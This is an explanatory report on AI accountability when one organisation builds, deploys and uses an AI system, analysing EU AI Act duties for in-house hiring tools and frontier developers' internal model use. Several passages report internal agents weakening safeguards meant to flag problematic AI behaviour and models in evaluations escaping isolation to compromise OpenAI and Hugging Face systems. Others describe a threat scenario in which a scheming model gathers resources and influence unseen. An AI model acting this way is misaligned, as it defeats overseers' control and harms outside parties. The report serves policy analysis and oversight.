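# AI accountability when the developer, the deployer and the user are the same organisation

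## One organisation in every role: the definitions and the main cases

Accountability for an AI system means that an identifiable organisation owes duties concerning it, has to show whether it met them, and bears the consequences if it did not. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly divided those duties along a supply chain. A developer builds and supplies the system, and another organisation, the deployer, puts it to use. Someone at the deployer works with the output, which may benefit or harm a person outside both organisations. For example, when a bank buys credit-scoring software, the vendor documents what the software can do, the bank monitors how it performs on real applicants, a loan officer reads the score, and the applicant gets the loan or doesn't. If the scores look wrong, the bank has a reason to complain to the vendor, which in turn has a reason to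 ask how the bank used the software.

Sometimes the developer, the deployer and the user of an AI system are the same organisation. For example, an employer may write its own program for sorting job applications, or an AI company may use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. Colleagues then build, run and use the same system, and because nobody buys it, there is no customer to complain to a supplier. The accountability that remains depends partly on which legal duties still apply and partly on whether anyone outside the organisation could find out that something had gone wrong.

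### The roles and their names

The EU AI Act, the Union's general regulation of artificial intelligence, has the most detailed legal vocabulary for the chain of developer, deployer and user. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's 68 definitions, has no entry for "developer". The nearest term is *provider*, which means any person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. An employer that hires a contractor to write its screening tool and runs the tool under its own name is therefore a provider, even though it wrote none of the code. A *deployer* is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

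Either of two events makes a developer a provider. *Placing on the market* is the first time that a system or general-purpose model becomes available on the Union market. *Putting into service* is the supply of a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". The phrase "for own use" is important when one organisation holds several roles, because it allows for a firm that supplies itself. It is an open legal question how far the phrase covers a frontier model used only inside the company that developed it. The law firm Freshfields notes that most of the Act's obligations fall on providers, including risk management, conformity assessment and extensive documentation.

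The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act used "user" for the organisation under whose authority a system operates. Parliament's amendments of June 2023, in the text on EUR-Lex, replaced the word with "deployer" and left the rest of that sentence almost unchanged. Older commentary on the duties of "users" is therefore mostly about companies rather than the individuals who operate the systems. An amendment in Parliament's transport committee, which the tracking site Parltrack dates to May 2022, would have defined an "end-user" as someone who uses the system under the deployer's authority through a job or a contract. The Act's 68 definitions include no such term, so they give no separate role to a loan officer or a researcher at an AI company. Here, "user" has its ordinary meaning of the person or team that operates the system. Inside an AI company, it can also mean another AI agent,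 a program that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools.

The third party is anyone outside the organisation who has not chosen to use the system but can be affected by it. Article 2 of the Act, as reprinted in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes "affected persons" in the Union among those to whom the law applies, but Article 3 does not define the term.

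AI companies do not always use these words in the legal sense. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cybersecurity, defines deployers as organisations that serve models or applications to end users. A company that runs a model only for its own staff hardly counts as a deployer by that definition, but it could well be one under the Act, which defines deployers by use and authority.

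In a recital they proposed in 2023, Parliament's negotiators gave a reason for separating the roles of provider and deployer. They said that some risks come from a system's design and others from how people use it, and that deployers can spot dangers the developers did not foresee because deployers know the setting and the people likely to be affected. Several of the Act's definitions assume that there are two parties. For example, instructions for use are information that a provider gives a deployer, and one aim of a recall is to return a system from deployers to its provider.

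On this reasoning, combining the roles should have an advantage, because the people who trained the system and the people who see it at work can talk directly, with no contract or trade secret in the way. But it also removes a separate organisation with its own money and reputation at risk and a motive to report bad news. Whether combining the roles helps or hurts therefore cannot be settled from the definitions, because it depends on whether builders and users in the same organisation tell each other unwelcome things and whether anybody acts on them.

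### Three cases

The drafters foresaw that one organisation might hold several roles. The Commission's proposal already mentioned public authorities that put high-risk systems, the category with the fullest duties under the Act, into service for their own use. The definition of a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into a system, expressly includes companies that made the model themselves. But organisations can combine roles in quite different ways.

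An ordinary firm may build a tool for its own use. The clearest example is an employer that builds its own hiring program. The employer is both provider and deployer, its recruiters are the users, and the applicants are third parties who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. The technology is usually narrow and the possible harm familiar, such as discrimination. Applicants also know that they applied and were rejected, so they have a starting point for a complaint.

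Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, may use unreleased models internally. These models are general-purpose and often used to build other AI systems, and outsiders may not know they exist.

Some developers run their own public service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The company is both developer and deployer, but millions of users remain outside it. They notice failures, post about them and can switch to another provider. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that come from a public release: user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Regulators get at least some of this information whether or not the company discloses anything. The public service is therefore useful mainly as a comparison. The main cases are the firm with its own tool and the frontier developer with its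 unreleased model, since neither has outside users.

Some arrangements do not fit neatly into these categories. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, a model from his company xAI, would "literally read every post" on a social network to match people with content. The network's members are customers of the platform, and the model affects them every day, but they do not operate it and cannot see how it assesses them. They are third parties in relation to the ranking model, so the case belongs with that of a firm that builds a tool for itself, though at a scale of a hundred million items a day.

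### How frontier developers use their own models

The usual name for the frontier case is *internal deployment*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but exclude tools still under construction, since internal deployment means that the system is already doing productive work. Meta's definition, which Pistillo quotes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". This wording leaves out users that are not personnel. Pistillo also warns that the term, as companies and researchers use it, is broader than the Act's "deployer". It covers models that a company will release next month as well as models that it will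 never release, and work in the legal or personnel department as well as research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Under internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour. Research and internal deployment are harder to separate in practice when a company starts using a model for work before it has finished training it.

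AI companies now use their own models internally before releasing them. The standard example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. More recent evidence comes from system cards, the technical documents that companies publish alongside new models. As Pistillo reports, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during the late stages of training, and use spread over time. Anthropic also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. So there may be no point at which the builders hand a finished product to the users, and therefore no natural time for an inspection.

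The fullest account of the work models do inside their own developer is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September. OpenAI staff sorted the output of the company's coding agents using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Agents had become so good at repairing research infrastructure that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for stuck colleagues, and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude has diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair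 and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

Work of this kind needs permissions that no customer's chatbot has. Kwon and Casper list read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, permission to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, so a careless or malicious employee could redirect the whole system. Stix and colleagues went further in 2025 and imagined models with permission to read, change and execute their own oversight mechanisms or those of their successors. They acknowledged that they had no public evidence of this. OpenAI provided some in October 2026, when it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

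Internal versions also often run with fewer safeguards. A released model has normally been trained to refuse harmful requests and runs behind content filters. Researchers frequently use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with experiments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have less incentive to safeguard internal models, since safeguards often reduce capability. Protecting customers also protects a company's reputation and sales, but protecting the company from its own model's behaviour in internal use does much less for either.

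Organisations do sometimes restrict their own use of a model, so internal use is not simply a laxer version of public use. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest class of model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined work on the model to research environments with higher security. According to the company's published figures, the computing power that its researchers gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that reduction. OpenAI had other uses for the same machines, and its researchers moved most of the freed capacity to models that the restriction did not cover.

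The users are staff and, increasingly, other agents. This change is recent even at OpenAI. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that for the first few months after the public release of Codex, the company's coding agent, employees still turned to ChatGPT by default. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. For the autumn, The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and says that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. These counts include agents that other agents started. The direct user of such an agent is software, even if a person launched the work.

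The autumn numbers come from a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out its main results:

| OpenAI's estimate | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
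| Success at monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Success at writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |
| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |

The August spending figures are from the September post. None of these numbers measures capability cleanly. Researchers may have begun giving agents more of the jobs that agents do well, as OpenAI acknowledges. The dollar amounts value usage at the prices that outside customers pay, so switching to a more expensive model raises them even if the amount of work stays the same. And "unaided" applies to only some of the work, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September post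 had needed at least one human intervention.

The spread between researchers may matter more for accountability than the averages do. Fortune (2026) noted a gap of more than ten to one between heavy and typical users in August, and the gap was almost as wide in October. A modest number of people each direct a large amount of the agents' work, so a supervisor who wants to know what the company's models are doing has to watch them most closely. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Anyone inside the company who proposes switching the agents off for safety therefore has to persuade colleagues who value them highly.

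Anthropic measures the same trend differently, using an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude generates some of the ratings behind the index. METR, an independent evaluation group, tried to check the effect and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance was probably the main cause. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the published version have to take much of that judgement on trust.

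### Why outsiders have a stake

One can fairly ask why this should concern the public, since a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't deceive customers or sell them a defective product. Withholding a model can also be the careful choice. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but held it back for more than a year and used the time for safety research, which Stix and colleagues praise in their report. Most internal uses of AI are probably harmless, and the report excludes small, specialised systems for roughly that reason.

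A system can hurt people who never dealt with its maker. OpenAI reports that in 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face was neither deployer nor user in that evaluation, and it had no contractual say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI distinguishes "research" from "internal deployment", and a sandboxed evaluation looks more like research. A rule that applied only once a model had started productive work could therefore miss this kind of event.

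Kwon and Casper make a less dramatic argument that may persuade more people. Internal use comes before external use and affects it. If a company's best models help to choose, write and test the next ones, then decisions that no outsider can examine shape what the public will get and how soon. Even people who care only about released products therefore have a reason to care about internal use.

Stix and colleagues base their case on two threat scenarios. In one, people lose control of AI systems that help to build their own successors. This scenario begins with a system that is misaligned, meaning that its goals deviate from what its developers intended, and that pursues those goals covertly and strategically, which is called *scheming*. If a company unknowingly uses such a system for AI research, the system gets computing power, access to code and a role in training the next generation. It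 can then gather resources and influence while appearing to do good work, and a competent schemer would by definition be hard to catch. Even without scheming, automated research could speed up AI progress so much that governments and the company's own overseers cannot keep pace, because each model helps to produce a better one sooner.

The evidence cited for this scenario in 2025 was limited to clumsy scheming in controlled experiments. Automation was then a forecast, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have figures measuring it. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Alignment remains unsolved by the developers' own account. OpenAI wrote in its September post that it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). This falls well short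 of showing that the scenario will happen, but the developer, which has the most information, does not claim to have ruled it out.

In the other scenario, people gain too much control. Rapid AI progress inside a company could give it economic and political power that nobody outside had noticed, and this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. It matters who inside the company can use the models. Stix and colleagues describe models open to the whole staff, to selected teams, or to a handful of leaders, and they expect the least oversight when only leaders have access, under strict confidentiality. They also expect competition to push companies toward this kind of secrecy. If the firm that gets far ahead can take the whole market, it benefits from hiding its best model from rivals and may stop selling it altogether.

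The record since then gives this forecast little support. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were all released to the public after internal use, so their developers still preferred selling to keeping them private, at least for those models. A defender of the scenario can rightly reply that the models worth worrying about are the ones nobody has heard of, but then the absence of evidence can neither support nor weaken the forecast. Only information from inside the companies could settle the question, and so far outsiders get most of that information when a company decides to publish it.

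## Which provider and deployer duties survive when one organisation holds both

Hiring software is a good test case for combining the roles, because the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk and sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Suppose a logistics company receives 10,000 applications a year for 100 jobs. At first it buys a tool that reads each CV and ranks the applicants for its recruiters. Later its own engineers write a replacement, which the company runs under its own name. The company was already a deployer and is now legally a provider as well, though applicants might not notice the change.

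Both versions of the tool are high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes screening CVs and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tells employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human check does not change. A provider can exempt a tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not one that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their likely job performance is almost certainly profiling.

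The reasoning in the draft's chapter on general principles covers companies that build tools for themselves, although the chapter does not discuss them. A provider has to assess a system's intended purpose before selling it or putting it into service, even for its own use. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has written in instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. If a vendor's terms of service exclude hiring but its advertisements promote the system for hiring, the European Commission would go by the overall presentation. A tool built in-house has no advertisements, so evidence of its purpose is harder to find, and an inspector has to rely on the company's internal papers and on how its recruiters use the tool.

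The company also has to decide where its system begins and ends. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes in-house teams unsure whether they may draw the boundary around the AI component alone or should include the software it plugs into. A wider boundary means more to document, log and oversee. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding and were still a draft in September 2026, would treat several connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This would stop a company from splitting a ranking tool into parts that each look harmless.

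### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed to start the Annex III duties once technical standards were available, with a delay of at most sixteen months. Parliament and the Council instead set a fixed date at the end of those sixteen months.

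The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment, registration and monitoring. But these articles concern systems classed as high-risk, so they cannot apply to any system until the classification rules take effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the duty to report serious incidents. Providers and deployers both already have one modest duty, to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

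Late standards are the main reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Act presumes that a system built to such standards complies with the corresponding requirements. Until the rest appear, the logistics company's engineers would have to work out what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking drivers and warehouse managers.

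According to *Employment Spotlight*, a note for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems in use before the duties begin on 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts using its own ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet the high-risk duties, though the Act's prohibitions and ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

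Buyers can benefit from this exemption too. If a vendor lawfully sold the first copy of a product before the date, later copies are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A vendor's customers usually hear about a new version, but in-house engineers may adjust a tool every week, and only the company sees the changes. The company is also the first to judge whether they amount to a significant change.

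### The duties with a bought tool

The vendor has most of the duties. Before the first sale, it has to run a risk management process, in which it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to write technical documentation and instructions for use, build in automatic logging, and design controls that let a person oversee and override the ranking. It then has to check the system against the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment), sign a declaration of conformity and register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission's FAQ also lists running a quality management system, keeping the documentation for ten years, and taking corrective action when something goes wrong. After the sale, the vendor has to collect and analyse data on the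 tool's performance (post-market monitoring).

The company's duties as deployer are mostly in Article 26. It must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the competence and authority for it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it suspects that the tool presents a risk even when recruiters use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces these rules. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

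When the company switches to its own tool, all of these duties fall on it. The table sorts them by what happens to each.

| Effect of combining the roles | Duty | Bought tool | Own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still binds | Risk management | Vendor | Company |
| Still binds | Technical documentation | Vendor | Company |
| Still binds | Logs | Vendor builds the logging; each keeps the logs it controls | Company does both |
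| Still binds | Human oversight | Vendor designs the controls; company assigns the people | Company does both |
| Still binds | Registration | Vendor | Company |
| Still binds | Suspending use and informing the authority | Company | Company |
| Still binds | Information for workers and applicants | Company | Company |
| Still binds | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Company, but only if it is in a covered group | The same |
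| Becomes a message to oneself | Instructions for use | Vendor to company | Engineers to recruiters |
| Becomes a message to oneself | Following the instructions | Company follows the vendor's | Company follows its own |
| Becomes a message to oneself | Warning the provider | Company to vendor | Recruiters to engineers |
| Loses a second party's pressure | Conformity assessment | Vendor declares; a buyer can refuse | Company declares and accepts |
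| Loses a second party's pressure | Post-market monitoring | Vendor hears from many customers | Company hears from its own staff |

### The duties with the company's own tool

Risk management may improve when the company builds the tool itself. Its engineers can ask the recruiters which jobs the tool will cover and which kinds of CV tend to cause errors, whereas a vendor has to guess for all its customers. But the company also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and most of that risk falls on applicants, who have no part in the decision.

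Technical documentation keeps most of its value when one organisation is both provider and deployer, because its main readers were always the authorities. Logs become weaker evidence. If a vendor hosts a hiring tool, the vendor and the employer each have records that can be used to check the other's account of why an applicant came last. If the tool is in-house, the company may hold the only records.

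Human oversight depends more on the people involved. If a recruiter keeps overriding the ranking, that is a sign that the ranking is poor, and engineers in the same building can find this out within a day. But the recruiter may hesitate to override a tool that the head of personnel commissioned. The European Commission says in its answers that the Act requires no particular internal governance, apart from an accountability framework within the quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. So the company can comply even if the engineers and the recruiters report to the same manager.

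For registration at least, combining the roles gives the public more information. If the logistics company buys a tool, the public database lists the vendor, and the company, as a private employer, does not have to register. An applicant therefore cannot look up whether the company uses the tool. Once the company is the provider, it has to register under its own name, describe what the tool is for and supply the instructions for use.

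The duties to inform people do not change, because they never involved the vendor. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must tell them and their representatives, which would cover a warehouse worker who applies for promotion. A separate paragraph of Article 26 requires notice to outside applicants.

Deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if they are public bodies, are private companies that provide public services, or use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private logistics company would not have to carry one out for a hiring tool. A public hospital that uses such a tool to screen nurses would have to describe who is affected, what harm they might suffer and how staff will oversee the system, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. In similar cases, the Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment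 by the provider. If the hospital built the tool, it could rely on its own earlier assessment, but it would still have to notify the authority of the results.

The duty to provide instructions for use changes more. A vendor writes them partly to protect itself if a customer misuses the product, so it has a reason to state the tool's limits plainly, such as poor performance on foreign qualifications. An in-house team has less reason to write these limits down for colleagues it can talk to. The company can also rewrite instructions that its recruiters find inconvenient, whereas a buyer has to follow them or ask the vendor to change them. The company would still have to revisit the risk assessment, and a large enough change requires a new conformity assessment.

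The deployer's warning to the provider becomes a conversation between colleagues. It may well reach the provider faster than a letter would reach a vendor, but a letter leaves a dated record in two organisations, so the vendor cannot later deny that it knew. Inside one company, a worried recruiter may mention the problem in a meeting, and the only record may be someone's memory. The duty to inform the market surveillance authority still applies, but it depends on somebody in the company concluding that the tool presents a risk.

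Conformity assessment of hiring tools does not require an outside assessor, even when the vendor and the buyer are separate companies. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, third-party assessment currently concerns only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III. For the other uses, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality system and documentation against the Act. The buyer may therefore be the only outsider who examines a vendor's tool before it goes into use. The buyer can ask for test results, run a trial on last year's applications, or go to a competitor. When a company builds the tool itself, there is no outside buyer, and the Act does not require another outsider to examine the tool before use.

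Post-market monitoring has less data to draw on when the provider is also the only deployer. A vendor with forty customers can compare them, and the pooled data may reveal a pattern too faint to see at one employer, such as lower scores for applicants over fifty. Some of those customers will also complain. The company has only its own applicants to study, although it can follow the people it hires for years, which a vendor rarely can. The Omnibus dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template and gave providers more freedom to design their own plans, with guidance due by 2 September 2027. That guidance will be the main outside reference on adequate monitoring for a company that monitors itself.

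### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company can also become both provider and deployer of a tool it bought. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system, for instance by retraining the vendor's ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions in a way the original conformity assessment did not foresee. The same applies if it makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

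The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. The Omnibus added a list of what the original provider must give the new one: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Failing to supply these can now lead to a fine. But the original provider owes nothing if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

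This exception matters most when a company uses a general office chatbot to rank CVs. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft as confirming that whoever directs a multi-purpose system to a high-risk use carries the regulatory burden. But it notes that the draft also treats a chatbot marketed for almost anything as high-risk from the start, unless the vendor has excluded high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. Without that exclusion, the vendor is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the company is only the deployer. If the vendor has excluded those uses, the company becomes the provider, and the exclusion will usually release the vendor from the duty to help.

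A company that ignores a chatbot's terms of use in this way would have all the duties of a provider, including documenting a design it did not choose and assessing risks from training data it has never seen. In practice it could hardly comply, so the sensible course would be to stop using the chatbot this way. The new duty to hand over information therefore mainly helps companies that rebrand or modify a tool already sold for hiring. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may change these boundaries.

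Companies that build their own tools seldom build every part. If the logistics company's engineers start from another firm's general-purpose model, Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. This involves a second organisation, but as a seller, which has little reason to ask how the tool treats applicants and may never find out.

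### Whether one owner makes responsibility clearer

There is a good case for combining the roles. Suppose the tool bought from a vendor ranks women below equally qualified men. The vendor can blame the company's job descriptions, and the company can blame the vendor's training data. Each holds part of the evidence and has a legal reason not to share it. The Omnibus lists what companies must hand over and sets fines for refusing, which suggests that legislators did not expect them to share this information willingly.

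A company that builds and uses its own hiring tool has nobody else to blame for the harm it causes. The company chose the data, wrote the job descriptions, saw the rankings and could have switched the tool off at any time. No information is lost between a supplier and a customer, and a regulator can see at once who was best placed to prevent the harm.

The Omnibus also simplifies supervision where the same company or group developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office, a Commission body, becomes the only supervisor for most uses of that system, including hiring. Its authority extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. If OpenAI used a tool built on its own model to screen applicants in Europe, the AI Office would supervise it as both provider and deployer, but a national authority would supervise a customer that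 used the same tool.

A company that clearly controls a hiring tool will want to fix errors that harm the company, but the argument assumes it will want to fix the others too. If the tool recommends people who cannot do the job, the company sees their poor work and bears the loss. It has much less reason to fix errors that harm the people the tool rejects. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants for 100 posts would do well, but the tool wrongly marks down 500 of those 2,000 because they took time off to care for children. The company still has 1,500 good candidates, or fifteen for each post, so it loses almost nothing, while the 500 lose their chance of a job. The company is also unlikely to discover the error, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed. An employer that follows only its own interests will therefore correct the tool's mistakes about people it hires and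 leave many of its other mistakes uncorrected.

A separate vendor does not bear the applicants' losses either, but it has customers who worry about discrimination claims. A cautious customer can ask how the tool scores women, older people or carers before signing a contract. If the vendor improves the tool in response, applicants to its other customers also benefit. This pressure ultimately comes from the applicants' legal rights. Those rights still exist when the employer builds its own tool, and the employer may even be easier to hold liable, but there is no longer a negotiation before the tool goes into use in which someone with money at stake could refuse it.

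Under the Act, applicants can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and they can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus also lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through that authority. These routes work at least as well against one company as against two, but they depend on somebody suspecting a problem, and an applicant can't tell from a single rejection letter whether the tool was fair. Combining the roles makes responsibility clearer and a complaint easier to pursue, but it also removes the separate customer who might have noticed the problem first.

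People whom a frontier developer's internal research might harm have even less protection, because the high-risk duties apply only to listed uses. The European Commission describes the list in Annex III as exhaustive, and building or testing AI is not on it. From December 2027, the duties in the table will apply when a frontier developer uses a model to screen its job applicants in Europe, but not when it uses the same model to rewrite its training code, however much damage a mistake could do to other companies.

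## Whether the EU AI Act reaches a model that never leaves the company

The EU AI Act also sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. Unlike the high-risk duties, these already apply. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. The Act does not state whether these duties cover a model that a company trains, uses for its own work and never releases. Pistillo argues from the Act's provisions that it can cover most such models, but treats the question as open.

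The EU AI Act has different rules for models and for systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that allow it to do something. There is a good argument that the Act covers a system its developer uses only in-house. The argument that it covers the model inside that system is weaker, but most of the duties that would constrain a frontier developer apply to the model.

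### Coverage of the system

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever the providers are based. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo applies these words to a developer that gives its own staff access to an unreleased system. The phrase "for own use" would have no function if it did not cover a company that supplies itself, and no payment is needed. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available. The definition of an AI system does not depend on who gives the system instructions or reads its answers.

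Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union, wherever the developer built the system. If engineers in Paris use a coding agent that their employer built in California, the employer is arguably a deployer in the Union.

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used in the Union. Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe, who use them.

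Pistillo also considers a broader reading, under which internal use is itself a form of placing on the market. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules takes commercial activity to mean providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. A developer that uses its own system for business purposes might therefore have placed it on the market. Pistillo rightly doubts this reading, which strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Legislators would hardly have needed to mention own use separately if placing on the market already covered it.

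### Coverage of the model

The main argument that the Act does not cover internal models rests on Article 2(1)(a), which treats models and systems differently. The Act applies to providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, but to providers of general-purpose models only if they place them on the market. On a plain reading, a company can use its own model internally without triggering the model duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which marks the changes made in 2026, shows no change to this wording, though the Digital Omnibus altered other parts of the article.

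Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the passage. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The models that frontier developers use internally are mostly general-purpose models.
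2. To get useful work from a model, the developer connects it to code, computing power and other tools, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. The developer puts that system into service when its staff in the Union start using it.
4. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market, and the model duties apply.

Pistillo's examples include AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the models that underlie it. A model that nobody had built into a system would stay outside the Act until release, but there can't be many such models in productive use. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system mention components as basic as input and output interfaces, so adding a chat window for staff may be enough to turn a model into a system.

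The Commission seems to accept the principle behind Recital 97. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) describes a scenario from the Commission's guidelines in which one company supplies a model outside the Union and another builds it into a system. The Commission treats the model as placed on the market once that system goes on sale or into service in the Union. But that scenario involves two companies. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls Recital 97's rule a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and criticises the guidelines for quoting it without explaining its limits.

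Recital 97 is also a weak basis for a rule, because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override articles. Pistillo cites this case law against a different recital, one that seems to widen the exemption for research, but the same objection applies to Recital 97. If Article 2(1)(a) deliberately leaves out putting models into service, a recital that brings it back comes close to changing the law. Pistillo's side can reasonably reply that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means, but a developer facing a fine would certainly contest this.

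The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may also exclude a model that never leaves the company. Article 3(63), as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A coding agent that helps to train its successor is used for development in the ordinary sense of the word. If that use excludes the agent's model from the definition, none of the duties for general-purpose models can apply, however capable the model is.

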